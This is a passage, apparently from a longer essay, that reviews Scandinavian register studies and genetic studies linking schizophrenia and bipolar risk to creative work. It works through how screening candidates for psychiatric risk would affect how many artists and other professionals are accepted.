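The choice of definition matters. People who met the narrow definition make up only a quarter of those who met the broad one. If they had a clear excess of schizophrenia and the whole group barely had one, the other 144,000 or so people with artistic training can have had little or no excess. MacCabe and colleagues also found stronger associations for the visual arts than for the performing arts. They suggest that the link may be with creativity itself, because nearly everyone in the visual arts makes new things while many performers interpret other people's work. This is plausible, but painting also suits people who prefer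 to work alone, and a preference for solitude can be an early feature of schizophrenia.

Intelligence does not explain the result. Among 1,680,414 men with scores from military conscription, adjusting for IQ made almost no difference.

### How many art students fall ill

The number of art students affected depends on how common the illness is in the population as well as on the odds ratio of 1.90, which can sound alarming on its own. In this study, 20,333 people had schizophrenia, or 4.56 in 1,000.

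1. Turn the rate into odds: 0.00456 ÷ 0.99544 = 0.00459.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.00459 × 1.90 = 0.00871.
3. Turn the odds back into a rate: 0.00871 ÷ 1.00871 = 0.00864, or 8.6 in 1,000.

The same steps for the other two disorders give these figures.

| Hospital diagnosis | Population, per 1,000 | Odds ratio | Art students (narrow definition), per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 4.6 | 1.90 | 8.6 |
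| Bipolar disorder | 6.4 | 1.62 | 10.2 |
| Depression | 33.3 | 1.39 | 45.7 |

A rule against diagnosed schizophrenia or bipolar disorder would reject about 19 of every 1,000 art students, compared with 11 in the general population. If the rule also covered depression severe enough to need hospital treatment, it would reject about 65 of every 1,000 art students, compared with 44 in the general population, so more than 93 per cent of art students would still pass.

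These numbers are approximate. If the odds ratios come from the model that adjusts for education, 8.6 is probably too high. That model compares art students with people with equally long schooling, and well-educated people develop schizophrenia less often than the general population. But the youngest people in the study were 20 and had most of the period of risk ahead of them, so the lifetime figures for all three disorders would be higher.

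### Siblings, lawyers and diabetes

Here too, the parents' money or outlook might explain the association. To test this, MacCabe and colleagues found 147,477 people with artistic training, by the broad definition, who had a sibling without it. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same childhood home, so if the parents' money or outlook were the whole explanation, both siblings would be equally likely to have a diagnosis.

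The associations weakened but did not disappear when researchers compared siblings. Some weakening would happen anyway, because errors in the records weaken associations more in sibling comparisons than in comparisons of strangers. Family background therefore seems to explain only a small part of the link. Genes could still explain much of it, since full siblings differ in about half of the genes that vary between their parents.

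Drug use could also differ between siblings. Cannabis raises the risk of psychosis and may be more common in art schools. MacCabe and colleagues think drug use is an unlikely explanation because Kyaga and colleagues (2013) had found less alcohol and drug misuse in Sweden's creative professions as a whole. But that finding may not apply to art students, because those who develop serious drug problems may never enter the profession.

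As siblings, the dancer and the electrician have almost the same family history, so a screen based on relatives would normally accept both or reject both. An employer who asks only about parents, aunts and uncles would therefore miss the extra risk that remains when siblings are compared, because that risk is specific to the individual.

The researchers then ran two checks in which they expected to find no effect. The first was for diabetes, because a higher rate among art students would have meant a problem with the records or the method. Art students did not have more diabetes, and by the narrow definition they had slightly less in the simplest model. The second check replaced art students with the 50,933 people who had studied law. Law graduates had lower rates of all three psychiatric disorders, but adjusting for education removed the difference for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.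 This makes sense because an illness that begins at 19 can stop a person from finishing any degree. Art students had to finish their courses too, so the study may understate how often people who choose art become ill.

Timing remains a difficulty because psychosis and mania often build up over years before a hospital diagnosis. MacCabe and colleagues concede that mild symptoms or unusual moods may have drawn some people towards art before any doctor noticed them. In those cases, the early illness would have led to the art degree.

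### Academics and their relatives

Danish academics have much less mental illness than other people. In *Schizophrenia and Bipolar Illness in the Relatives of University Scientists*, Parnas, Sandsten and colleagues (2019) matched each of 11,803 tenured academics at the universities of Copenhagen, Aarhus and Southern Denmark with six people of the same age, sex and municipality. The academics' odds ratio was 0.17 for schizophrenia (0.11 to 0.26), 0.43 for bipolar disorder (0.27 to 0.70) and 0.44 for any mental disorder.

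This finding is compatible with the Swedish study because the two measure different stages of a career. An art degree shows only that a person once set out in a creative direction, while tenure also requires getting through ten or fifteen years of competition, which few people manage if they become psychotic at 24. If schizophrenia is as common among Danes in general as in MacCabe's Swedish sample, a rule excluding people with a psychiatric diagnosis would reject fewer than one in 1,000 tenured academics for schizophrenia.

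A rule based on relatives' diagnoses would affect academics more. Parnas and colleagues used the national register of psychiatric admissions and outpatient visits to compare the academics' relatives with the controls' relatives, more than half a million people in all. Schizophrenia was significantly more common among academics' siblings, children, and nieces and nephews. Bipolar disorder was significantly more common among their parents, grandparents, and nieces and nephews, and the excess among siblings was borderline (p = 0.05).

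The academics' parents had no excess of schizophrenia. Parnas and colleagues suggest this is because a parent's early, chronic illness makes it harder for a child to get through school and university. That explanation fits the Swedish finding that patients' children had little or no advantage in creative work.

The inverted U predicts this pattern of illness in the family and health in the creative person. However, the way the researchers adjusted for education could have produced some of it. Low intelligence is a risk factor for schizophrenia, so they used each relative's education as a stand-in for intelligence, but schizophrenia itself cuts education short.

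Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 siblings of academics fall ill, and the same share of controls' siblings. Among healthy siblings, 60 per cent of the academics' and 30 per cent of the controls' get a long education. Among ill siblings, 20 and 10 per cent do. Among siblings with a short education, the academics then have 8 ill and 396 healthy, and the controls have 9 ill and 693 healthy. The odds ratio is 1.56, although the illness is equally common in both kinds of family. In an academic family, a sibling who left school early is more likely to have done so because of illness than in a control family.

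Other register studies help show how much adjusting for education matters. Biasi and colleagues did not adjust for it, and found that healthy siblings of Danes with bipolar disorder were no more likely than other people to be academics. That gives some reason to doubt the borderline result for bipolar disorder in siblings, though the two studies also define academics differently. The schizophrenia result has better support, because the Swedish excess of university teachers among siblings of people with schizophrenia appeared without adjustment for education.

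Parnas and colleagues also analysed maternal and paternal half-siblings separately. Schizophrenia was significantly more common among the academics' maternal half-siblings than among the controls', but there was no significant increase among paternal half-siblings. If this difference is real, it would suggest, as in the Swedish comparison of half-siblings, that something in the home or the pregnancy contributes to the link.

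The data are too sparse to establish such a difference. The academics had 1,415 maternal half-siblings and only 636 paternal ones. The Swedish rate of schizophrenia predicts six or seven cases among the maternal half-siblings and about three among the paternal ones. A 50 per cent excess among the paternal half-siblings would add only one or two cases, too few for a statistical test to detect. Still, the Swedish half-siblings differed in the same direction, so the combined data from the two countries weakly favour an effect of upbringing, with no evidence against it.

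Half-siblings made up 16 per cent of the academics' siblings and 24 per cent of the controls', so academics' parents seem to have had children with fewer partners. A settled home may help a child towards a university career, but it cannot easily explain why these families would have more schizophrenia.

Parnas and colleagues acknowledge that academics are an imperfect stand-in for creative people. They say a university career is increasingly like any other job, and that the number of publications can count for more than their quality. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, they distinguish scientists absorbed in their subject from those who rise through committees and networks, and they worry that the second kind has become more common. They also could not find out which faculty anyone belonged to, so their sample mixes physicists with lawyers and management scholars. Nor could they tell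 which researchers were original and which were only diligent.

### Ministers, psychologists and social workers

Kyaga's study used accountants to represent respectable but less creative fields, and MacCabe's used law graduates. A single comparison profession can easily mislead. If psychiatric risk were just as common in the families of clergy and therapists as in those of creative people, a comparison with accountants or law graduates would not show it.

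Kendler and colleagues (2022), in *Is an elevated family-genetic risk for major psychiatric disorders specific to creative occupations?*, compared 59 occupational groups. They studied 1,137,354 native Swedes in managerial and educated occupations and gave each person a family genetic risk score for each of ten disorders. The score is based on illness among a person's relatives, from parents, siblings and children out to fifth-degree relatives such as second cousins, and uses no DNA. The researchers then averaged the scores within each occupation and corrected for the number of comparisons, because about 30 of the 590 possible comparisons would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone.

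When the researchers used finer occupational codes, visual artists, actors and authors stood out with raised scores. Their scores were highest for major depression, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and only modestly raised for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Authors also had raised scores for alcohol and drug problems. On its own, this result would have supported the link with creativity, though with the emphasis on different illnesses.

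But Kendler and colleagues found that some other Swedish professionals had a family psychiatric risk at least as high as that of artists such as painters. They included people in religious occupations such as minister, helping occupations such as psychologist and social worker, and teaching and academic occupations such as professor.

Kendler and colleagues also asked whether people had chosen their work because of their own illness. For example, someone with a high family risk might become depressed at 17, see a good therapist and decide to become one. The researchers adjusted for disorders that began before people chose an occupation. These earlier disorders explained a modest part of the pattern, mostly for depression and anxiety. Most of the extra family risk in these occupations therefore did not depend on the worker having been ill first.

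One part of the result seems to conflict with the earlier Swedish registers, in which siblings of people with depression were no more likely than average to do creative work. The different comparison groups can explain this, since Kyaga's controls came from the whole population, while Kendler and colleagues compared educated people with one another. Suppose a family risk of depression lowers a person's chance of getting any professional job by 10 per cent, but raises the chance of being an artist by 10 per cent among people who have such jobs. The two effects would nearly cancel in the whole population (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99), so the link would be visible only among professionals. The comparison within that group is more relevant to an employer whose candidates are all professionals.

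Statistical significance in a sample of this size is a poor guide to how many people a screen would reject. Suppose the average score in some occupation is a tenth of a standard deviation above the average for everyone, and an employer rejects the 5 per cent of candidates with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the rule would reject about 6.1 per cent of that occupation, or 7.4 per cent if the gap were a fifth of a standard deviation. Most members of the occupation would pass in either case.

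### Creativity or interests?

Kendler and colleagues' findings weaken the claim that the same way of thinking underlies creativity and psychiatric risk. Carson's model explains why a weak mental filter might help a poet, but it does much less to explain why social workers come from families with as much psychiatric risk. A simpler explanation would be that people from such families tend to prefer work with words, feelings and other people to work with machines or money. Growing up near a mentally ill relative might encourage that preference, and so might genes for temperament. Some of the jobs that suit it are creative, but many, such as social work, are not.

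Some evidence suggests that interests differ in this way before people start their careers. Campbell and Wang (2012), in *Familial Linkage between Neuropsychiatric Disorders and Intellectual Interests*, surveyed the students about to enter Princeton University in 2010, and 1,077 of the 1,313 replied. The students named the subject they expected to study and ticked the disorders that had occurred in their immediate family, including themselves, or in their grandparents. Compared with future students of science, mathematics and engineering, those who planned to study the humanities had 2.8 times the odds of reporting bipolar disorder, 2.5 times the odds of reporting major depression and 3.2 times the odds of reporting substance abuse. Future social scientists were in between. Autism showed the opposite pattern, with 3 per cent of the technical students reporting having an autistic sibling,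 compared with 1 per cent of the others.

These odds ratios and the 51 reports of bipolar disorder imply that about 16 of the 149 humanities students reported it in the family, compared with about 22 of the 527 technical students. A rule against any family history of bipolar disorder would therefore reject 11 per cent of the humanities students and 4 per cent of the technical students. This does not mean that the humanities students were nearly three times as inventive.

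The survey's numbers are small, and only 18 students reported schizophrenia, too few to analyse. Students who care about the humanities may also know more about their relatives' troubles. Reports of stroke, Parkinson's disease and brain injury hardly differed between the groups, so the humanities students were not reporting more illness of every kind, but they might still have been more willing to call an uneasy relative depressed.

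Aptitude could also steer people towards particular careers. *Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap between language ability* links genetic variants that favour language over mathematics at school both to psychiatric risk and to jobs such as writing, acting and music. The researchers could not tell whether people with these variants were more creative because of their language skills or had picked careers that required little mathematics. Buser, Ahlskog and colleagues (2023) also found genetic differences, including in variants related to mental health, between people in many Swedish careers and fields of study.

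The raised family risk among professors fits the theory that psychiatric risk is linked specifically to creativity, since the Swedish studies that started from patients counted university teachers as a creative occupation. The theory doesn't explain the raised risk among ministers, psychologists and social workers unless their work also counts as creative. One could argue that it does, since a sermon is a piece of writing and a good therapist improvises. But if the category expands whenever a new profession turns out to have a raised risk, no finding could count against the theory.

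A better answer is that different occupations may have similar scores for different reasons. A psychologist might have chosen the profession because of a depressed mother, while a sculptor might have inherited an unusual style of thought. Averages for whole occupations cannot rule this out, but they offer little support for it. This is because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are the disorders most relevant to an unusual style of thought, and artists' scores for them were only modestly raised.

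Defenders of the theory can also argue that a job title is a poor measure of creativity. They could compare people within one occupation, for instance by checking whether engineers who have a sibling with bipolar disorder obtain more patents than engineers of the same age and training who don't. If they do, the fact that clergymen also have relatives with psychiatric illness would hardly weaken the theory. If they don't, the excess of artists in these families would look much more like a result of career preferences.

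Studies that measure each person's creativity are much smaller than the register studies. *Creativity and transition to bipolar disorder* reports on 1,105 people aged 15 to 35 in the German Early-BipoLife project. Those at high risk of bipolar disorder reported more creative achievements than those at low risk, but the two groups did not differ on a test of artistic preference. The researchers followed the participants for more than two years and found no significant relationship between creativity and developing the disorder. However, only 25 people developed it, so the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than a rise of about 80 per cent in the odds for each standard deviation of creativity. Most of the associations in the register studies are smaller than that.

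The dispute over creativity affects which losses an employer should worry about. A rule based on family history would reject artists at a somewhat higher rate than average, even if their families' risk had nothing to do with their talent. By Kendler and colleagues' figures, the same would be true of psychologists, teachers and ministers. A firm that wanted to make a million copies of one excellent therapist would have as much reason to examine the rule as a firm that wanted a novelist.

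## Genetic scores for psychiatric risk and creative work

Relatives share homes, money and habits as well as genes, so the register studies could not separate these causes. A polygenic score partly avoids this problem because researchers calculate it from a person's own DNA, whereas the family risk scores in Kendler's study came from relatives' diagnoses. Researchers can therefore check whether healthy artists carry more of the variants that are common among patients, even if they have no ill relatives.

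### Building a score in one sample and testing it in another

The work has four steps.

1. Researchers compare the DNA of thousands of patients and thousands of controls, one variant at a time. Suppose a variant makes up 31 per cent of the copies of a gene among patients and 30 per cent among controls. The odds ratio is about 1.05, and its natural logarithm, 0.047, becomes the variant's weight.
2. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so several of them can reflect the same effect. Researchers often keep only one from each such group, so as not to count the effect several times.
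3. In a new sample, they count how many copies of each variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), multiply each count by the variant's weight and add up the results. Someone with two copies of the variant above gets 0.094 from it, and thousands of other variants add to or subtract from the total.
4. They check that people with higher scores more often have the illness, and then test whether those people also more often have some other trait, such as a creative job. They adjust for ancestry, because both gene frequencies and careers differ between populations.

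The two samples must not share any people. Otherwise, chance differences between the original patients and controls would reappear in the second sample and look like successful prediction.

### Artists in Iceland, Sweden and the Netherlands

In *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity*, Power and colleagues (2015) applied this method to 86,292 adults in Iceland. They counted people as creative if they belonged to a national society of visual artists, actors, dancers, musicians or writers. deCODE genetics (2015), the Icelandic company that led the study, reports that there were more than 1,000 such members. Keller and Visscher, in a commentary quoted by Bownds (2015), note that none of the participants had a known psychiatric illness. Diagnosed illness therefore can't have pushed these people out of ordinary jobs and into art.

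Members of the artistic societies had higher scores for both schizophrenia (p = 5.2 × 10⁻⁶) and bipolar disorder (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶). The researchers then found the link again in four Swedish and Dutch samples (p = 0.0021 and 0.00086), where they identified creative people by occupation or by questionnaires about their activity in the arts. Keller and Visscher put the size of these samples at more than 27,000 people, and deCODE put it at about 35,000.

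The difference in scores is small, however. In its announcement, deCODE described members of the Icelandic societies as 17 per cent more likely than other people to carry the risk variants, and gave a figure of nearly 25 per cent for creative people in the other two countries. This can't be literally true of a score, because everybody carries many of the variants. It probably means that the odds of being an artist rise by 17 per cent with each standard deviation of the score. The p-values fit this reading, since a rise of 15 or 16 per cent among about 1,000 artists would produce roughly the values that Power and colleagues found. About 12 in 1,000 people in the Icelandic sample belonged to an artistic society, so the figure would be about 14 in 1,000 among people one standard deviation above the average score.

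Power and colleagues found that closer kinship between artists and patients could not account for the link. In a country as small as Iceland, artists might be related to patients, and if that explained the link, the result would add little to what the registers had already shown. The finding also weakens the idea that people turn to the arts because they grew up near a mentally ill relative. CultureCase (2016), a research digest, reports that the link remained after the researchers allowed for education.

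### How much the scores explain

In Iceland, the schizophrenia score explained 5.5 per cent of the variation in who had schizophrenia, and the bipolar score explained 1.2 per cent for bipolar disorder. Some later papers mistakenly apply these percentages to creativity, but the scores explained only about 0.25 per cent of its variation. Hyperallergic's *Icelandic Scientists Find Link Between Creativity and Mental Disorders* quotes the geneticist David Cutler, who compared this to 13 feet of the mile between an unartistic person and an artist.

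Cutler's comparison makes the link sound slightly weaker than it is. Explained variance is the square of a correlation, so 0.25 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.05. The score also captures only about 5.5 per cent of the variation in liability to schizophrenia. If the score is linked to art only through that liability, then the full liability would explain about 4.5 per cent (0.25 ÷ 5.5) of the variation in artistic work, which is still small but eighteen times as large as the share the score explains.

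The same calculation for bipolar disorder gives 0.25 ÷ 1.2, or about 21 per cent, which is implausibly high. If the link were that strong, siblings of bipolar patients would have more than twice the normal odds of doing creative work, but their odds ratio in the Swedish registers is between 1.20 and 1.33. The calculation is very rough, partly because percentages for rare and common outcomes are not strictly comparable. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the variants in the bipolar score are linked to artistic work in some way that doesn't depend on the risk of illness.

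An employer who rejected candidates with high scores would therefore reject a slightly larger share of artists than of other people, but could not tell from the score whether a particular candidate was creative.

### Creativity tests and the pull of language

Membership of an artistic society depends on tastes, contacts and money as well as ideas. In 2020, *Genome-wide Association Study of Creativity Reveals Genetic Overlap With Psychiatric Disorders* used a creativity test instead. Researchers tested 4,834 Han Chinese adults aged 18 to 45 and analysed the 4,664 with good enough data. People with higher genetic scores for schizophrenia tended to do better on the test. These scores explained 0.20 or 0.23 per cent of the variation in creativity, depending on how the researchers built them, which is close to the Icelandic figure for artists. Genetic scores for depression and for willingness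 to take risks were also linked to better results.

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because they are the highest the researchers obtained after trying several versions of each score. But psychiatric scores whose weights come from Europeans work less than half as well in East Asians, which could make the link look weaker than it is. Nobody knows whether these opposing errors cancel out. Still, this result is the best genetic evidence that the link with schizophrenia involves more than a choice of career.

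*The Association Between Schizophrenia Risk Variants and Creativity* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a smaller study of 580 healthy Han Chinese adults, found no association between creativity and a score made from ten schizophrenia variants. It did find one for a separate schizophrenia variant that European research had already linked to creativity. In a sample this size, a score that explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in creativity would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, and a ten-variant score should explain less than that. The missing association is therefore hardly evidence against the larger study.

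The link between genetic risk for schizophrenia and creative work may have a lot to do with writing. *A comprehensive investigation into the genetic relationship between music engagement and mental health* compared genetic scores with people's achievements rather than their job titles. People with higher scores for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression had more artistic achievements. When the researchers looked at each art separately, writing accounted for the results for schizophrenia and depression. Of the three scores, only the one for bipolar disorder was also associated with more scientific achievements.

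Danish school results also suggest that language matters. *Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap between language ability* included 12,487 young people with none of the six psychiatric disorders it studied. Among those with equal mathematics grades, each standard deviation increase in genetic score for schizophrenia was associated with language grades about 0.10 standard deviations higher. Among those with equal language grades, it was associated with mathematics grades 0.07 standard deviations lower. Pupils with schizophrenia, 97 per cent of whom were diagnosed after these exams, were also weak in mathematics but had no advantage in language. This is what one would expect if some of the genetic risk improves language ability but the early stages of illness, often years before diagnosis, remove the benefit.

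The excess of authors among Swedish patients and their siblings also fits this pattern. Verbal skill would help a novelist much more than a sculptor or an engineer. If it explains most of the link, screening against schizophrenia risk would remove some verbal talent but might barely affect other kinds of creativity.

### Looking for the genetics of creativity directly

Researchers can also start with creativity, search the whole genome for variants associated with it, and then compare the results with those for psychiatric disorders. This needs very large samples, so the two biggest studies used UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health data from about 500,000 British volunteers. Both had to infer creativity from the volunteers' jobs.

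In *A genome-wide association study of occupational creativity and its relations with well-being*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared people in artistic, scientific and managerial jobs with 57,955 people in conventional jobs, such as filing clerks and plastics process operatives. They estimated heritability from common genetic variants only, which gives lower figures than twin studies.

| Type of creative work | People | Heritability from common variants | Genetic correlation with intelligence |
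|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic | 6,625 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Scientific | 18,225 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Managerial | 42,998 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Creative work had positive genetic correlations with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and a negative one with neuroticism. The correlation with schizophrenia was stronger for artists than for managers. Hanson expects those who choose emulations to select for low neuroticism, which might not reduce creativity and might even increase it. But the correlation with neuroticism was weaker for artistic work than for managerial work, so it may partly reflect who gets promoted.

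The choice of groups makes these results hard to interpret. Nearly two thirds of the "creative" people were managers, including senior officers in the prison and ambulance services, and they were compared with people in jobs that mostly have lower pay and status. Variants linked to creative work were also linked to greater height, higher income and lower body mass index. Variants that help people into well-paid jobs, or that are more common in prosperous families, would produce the same pattern even if they had no effect on creativity.

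Li and colleagues tried to separate creativity from intelligence and education by subtracting the genetic effects on each. Subtracting the effects on intelligence removed the correlation with autism but changed little else. Subtracting the effects on education made several correlations non-significant. Those that remained included risk tolerance, height, income, job satisfaction and occupational status, none of which is a psychiatric disorder. Subtracting the effects on education may remove too much, since people often need a degree to enter a creative job and inventive people may enjoy studying. But the link in these data between psychiatric risk and creative jobs as a group could largely reflect a link between psychiatric risk and education.

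In *Genetic architecture of creativity and extensive genetic overlap with psychiatric disorders*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2022) studied 241,736 people and scored each person's occupation by its estimated probability of being creative, instead of classing it as creative or conventional. They used a machine-learning model that other researchers had trained on 59 occupations labelled creative and 61 labelled non-creative. The model estimated the probability for other occupations from their job descriptions, and everyone in the same occupation got the same score. Common genetic variants explained 8.6 per cent of the variation in these scores.

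The results for schizophrenia differ from those in Iceland. Kim and colleagues found no significant genetic correlation between schizophrenia and creative work, and people with a higher genetic score for schizophrenia had slightly less creative jobs. That association was absent when they counted only artists as creative. Type I bipolar disorder, the form with full mania, had a positive genetic correlation with creative work (0.12), while attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and major depression had negative ones (-0.48 and -0.20).

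Together, these findings suggest that genetic risk of schizophrenia is associated with artistic work, perhaps writing in particular, and that genetic risk of type I bipolar disorder is weakly associated with a wider range of creative jobs. On this evidence, a firm that wants emulated engineers would lose little by screening out people with high genetic scores for schizophrenia, and might gain if high scores are also associated with lower ability in mathematics.

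The two UK Biobank studies got different results when they accounted for education. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for years of education, their genetic results hardly changed, and the genetic correlation between the adjusted and unadjusted measures was 1.00. Li and colleagues instead subtracted genetic effects related to education, which removed many of their correlations. The results may differ because years in school only roughly reflect those genetic effects. Even so, a perfect correlation is surprising for a measure based on jobs that so often require a degree, and it is not a good reason to dismiss schooling as an explanation.

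Both groups counted everyone with the same job code as equally creative. A study that does this will detect genes that affect who becomes an engineer but mostly miss genes that affect which engineers have ideas, even with a larger sample.

A genetic score for creativity would do little to help an employer restore any creativity lost by screening for stability. Li and colleagues built scores from their own results and tested them on other people, and the scores explained at most 1.34 per cent of the variation in who held a leadership position. The employer would do better to look at a candidate's work.

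### Can the useful part be separated from the harmful part?

Kim and colleagues estimated that about 11,700 variants affect schizophrenia, creative work or both, and that about 9,300 of these affect both. This is compatible with a genetic correlation near zero if the shared variants work in different directions. Suppose 4,650 of them raise both creativity and the risk of schizophrenia, and 4,650 raise one and lower the other. If the effects are of similar size, they cancel and the correlation is near zero.

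In principle, someone could select against only the variants that raise psychiatric risk and lower creativity. But nobody knows which variants these are, because each has a tiny effect that researchers can barely measure. Researchers can make a cruder distinction between the genetic risk that schizophrenia shares with bipolar disorder and the risk it does not share.

In *Effects of Shared and Nonshared Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder Alleles on Cognition*, Richards, Fenner and colleagues (2025) used genomic structural equation modelling to estimate how much of each genetic variant's effect was common to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and how much made one disorder more likely than the other. They started with the published effects of more than seven million variants on each disorder. They then built one score from the shared effects and another from the remaining effects, and calculated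 both for UK Biobank volunteers who had no psychotic or bipolar disorder.

People with a higher shared score did worse on cognitive tests but had slightly more education. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 0.079 standard deviations lower general intelligence (a little over one IQ point) and about 1.6 per cent higher odds of having a higher qualification. Each standard deviation increase in the schizophrenia-specific score was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds of a higher qualification and very slightly lower intelligence. Lower intelligence explained only part of the shortfall in education. Richards and colleagues infer that the shared risk also affects traits other than intelligence that help people stay in education.

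A second team reached a similar result with the same technique. King's College London's *Advanced techniques separate genetic risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (2026) reports that Watson, Vassos and colleagues found 78 variants associated with both disorders and 63 specific to schizophrenia. In more than 380,000 UK Biobank participants, the shared genetic risk was again associated with more education, and the schizophrenia-specific risk with less. Unlike Richards and colleagues, they found that the shared risk had very little effect on IQ.

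The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Richards and colleagues based their measure of general intelligence on number memory, reaction time, matching pairs and a timed task of joining up numbers and letters, none of which tests vocabulary or general knowledge. *Different forms of intelligence show unique genetic links to psychiatric conditions* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Londono-Correa and colleagues separated such abilities genetically. They found that genetic risk for both disorders was associated with slower processing and weaker reasoning about new problems, but also with more accumulated knowledge and with the persistence and curiosity that help in education.

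A person's level of education doesn't show how creative they are, because diligence can be enough to earn a doctorate and some inventive people leave school at 16. Neither Richards and colleagues nor Watson and colleagues compared their scores with creative work or a creativity test. A link between the shared risk and creative jobs can't be inferred from other correlations. The shared risk correlates positively with knowledge, knowledge with openness to experience (a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination), and openness with creative jobs. But these correlations are so weak that the shared risk and creative jobs could still be unrelated or even negatively correlated.

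The shared part accounts for most of the genetic risk. Even if it turns out to include the creative benefit, an employer who ignored it, or a couple who did so when screening embryos, would leave most of that risk in place. In Richards and colleagues' model, the part specific to schizophrenia is also the exact reverse of the part specific to bipolar disorder, so rejecting people who score high on the schizophrenia part would favour people whose risk leans towards bipolar disorder. That might suit an employer who fears chronic psychosis more than mania, but it would not produce a stable workforce.

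### Families, partners and volunteers

A score calculated from someone's DNA also contains information about their parents, because all of that DNA came from them. If certain variants make parents more bookish, their children will tend to inherit those variants and also grow up in a house full of novels. In a study of unrelated people, the children's variants would then appear to have an effect that came partly from the home. The researchers who studied Danish school grades accept that this probably inflated their results, and the same problem affects comparisons of unrelated artists and clerks.

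Comparing siblings would largely separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so one brother can have a much higher schizophrenia score than the other although they grew up together. If the brother with the higher score more often became the artist, upbringing could not explain it. MacCabe and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing Swedish siblings, but they used diagnoses, which depend on many things besides inherited variants.

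Choice of partner can also create a genetic correlation. If artistic people tend to have children with people who have a high liability to psychosis, the children will inherit both tendencies even if no single variant affects both. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for their own correlations. In a simple model, artistic inclination in one partner correlates at 0.1 with liability in the other, and the two traits have heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Starting from no genetic correlation, one generation of such pairings would produce a genetic correlation of about 0.03, and many generations would raise it to about 0.06, half of the 0.12 that Kim and colleagues found for type I bipolar disorder. Partner choice is therefore a serious rival explanation for correlations this small, although the correlation of 0.1 between partners is only an assumption.

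Another weakness of the UK Biobank studies is that all their participants volunteered. Suppose that liability to psychosis is unrelated to education in the whole population, and that we take 1,000 people from each of four groups. The volunteering rates are invented.

| Group of 1,000 | Share who volunteer | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Low liability, long education | 10% | 100 |
| Low liability, short education | 6% | 60 |
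| High liability, long education | 8% | 80 |
| High liability, short education | 3% | 30 |

Among the volunteers, 73 per cent of those with high liability have a long education, compared with 63 per cent of those with low liability, even though liability and education are unrelated in the population. The differences that Richards and colleagues found are much smaller, so a much milder bias could produce them. Watson and colleagues' agreement with them does little to rule out such a bias, because both teams tested their scores on the same volunteers.

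The Danish researchers identified participants through national registers instead of relying on volunteers, and they too found a positive genetic correlation between bipolar disorder and overall school grades. The link between bipolar risk and success in education is therefore unlikely to be just a product of who joins UK Biobank. For schizophrenia, the correlation was weakly positive and not significant, so the Danish study does not provide the same support for a link, except in language.

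### Has creativity kept the risk variants in the population?

Kári Stefánsson, the head of deCODE, argues that the genetic variants that contribute to schizophrenia are common because they bring some reproductive advantage or did so in the past, according to WGBH's *Do creativity and schizophrenia share a small genetic link* (2015). People with schizophrenia have on average only about 40% as many children as other people, which would tend to remove the variants. On this view, healthy carriers gain enough from thinking differently to make up for patients having fewer children, an effect biologists call balancing selection.

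The evidence on family size does not support the idea that psychiatric risk variants persist because creative people have more children. Patients have fewer children than average, and any extra children their relatives have are too few to make up the difference. Li and colleagues also found that variants linked to creative work are associated with having fewer children, in both men and women, and with having the first child later. Contraception and long careers affect family size in modern Britain, so this finding doesn't rule out an advantage in the distant past. But supporting that claim would take evidence that creative people once had larger families, which a link between risk variants and art today does not provide.

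*Evolutionary genetics of the creativity psychosis connection* (2014) discusses an alternative explanation that requires no such advantage. Harmful mutations keep arising in the thousands of genes that affect the brain, and selection removes them only gradually, so every generation carries some of them. Selection is also very weak against a common variant that raises an already small risk of illness by a few per cent in relative terms. Such variants can persist for a very long time by chance, whether or not they contribute to creative work.

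## Schizotypal traits and how people produce unusual ideas

If inherited risk of psychosis helps some people create, it presumably does so by changing how they think. The usual proposal has three steps. A person notices material that most people would dismiss as irrelevant, connects it to seemingly unrelated ideas, then throws out the useless connections and develops the good ones. George de Mestral, the inventor of Velcro, noticed burrs sticking to his dog, thought of a fastener, and spent years making one that worked. Schizotypy should help with the first two steps but could easily interfere with the third.

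### Learning about something previously ignored

People and animals learn more slowly about a stimulus they have been ignoring. Psychologists call this *latent inhibition* and use it to measure how well someone filters out irrelevant material.

In a common version of the test, the participant first listens to a recording of nonsense syllables, with irrelevant bursts of noise in the background, and counts how often one syllable occurs. The recording then plays again while yellow discs appear on a screen, and the participant has to work out which sound predicts the discs. People who heard the noise in the first part usually take longer to identify it as the predictor than people who skipped that part, because they have learned to disregard it. Someone with weak latent inhibition shows little of this delay.

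Psychologists had mostly linked weak latent inhibition to psychosis. In *Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals*, Carson, Peterson and Higgins (2003) looked for a benefit in young people with high IQs. They studied 182 Harvard students, according to the Harvard Gazette (2003). In their two studies combined, students with many creative achievements had weaker latent inhibition than students with few (r = 0.31, or a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations).

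The best-known result comes from 25 participants under 21 who reported unusually high achievement in a single field. They were seven times more likely to have low latent inhibition than high. That means only about three of them had high latent inhibition, and if two more had, the ratio would have been about four to one.

*The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory* (2025) found a similar link using a different task, which measured learning by how well people batted. Among participants who had first encountered the target when it was irrelevant, those who batted better also did better at thinking of alternative uses for objects. The control group showed no such link, so the creative participants were probably not just better batters or faster learners.

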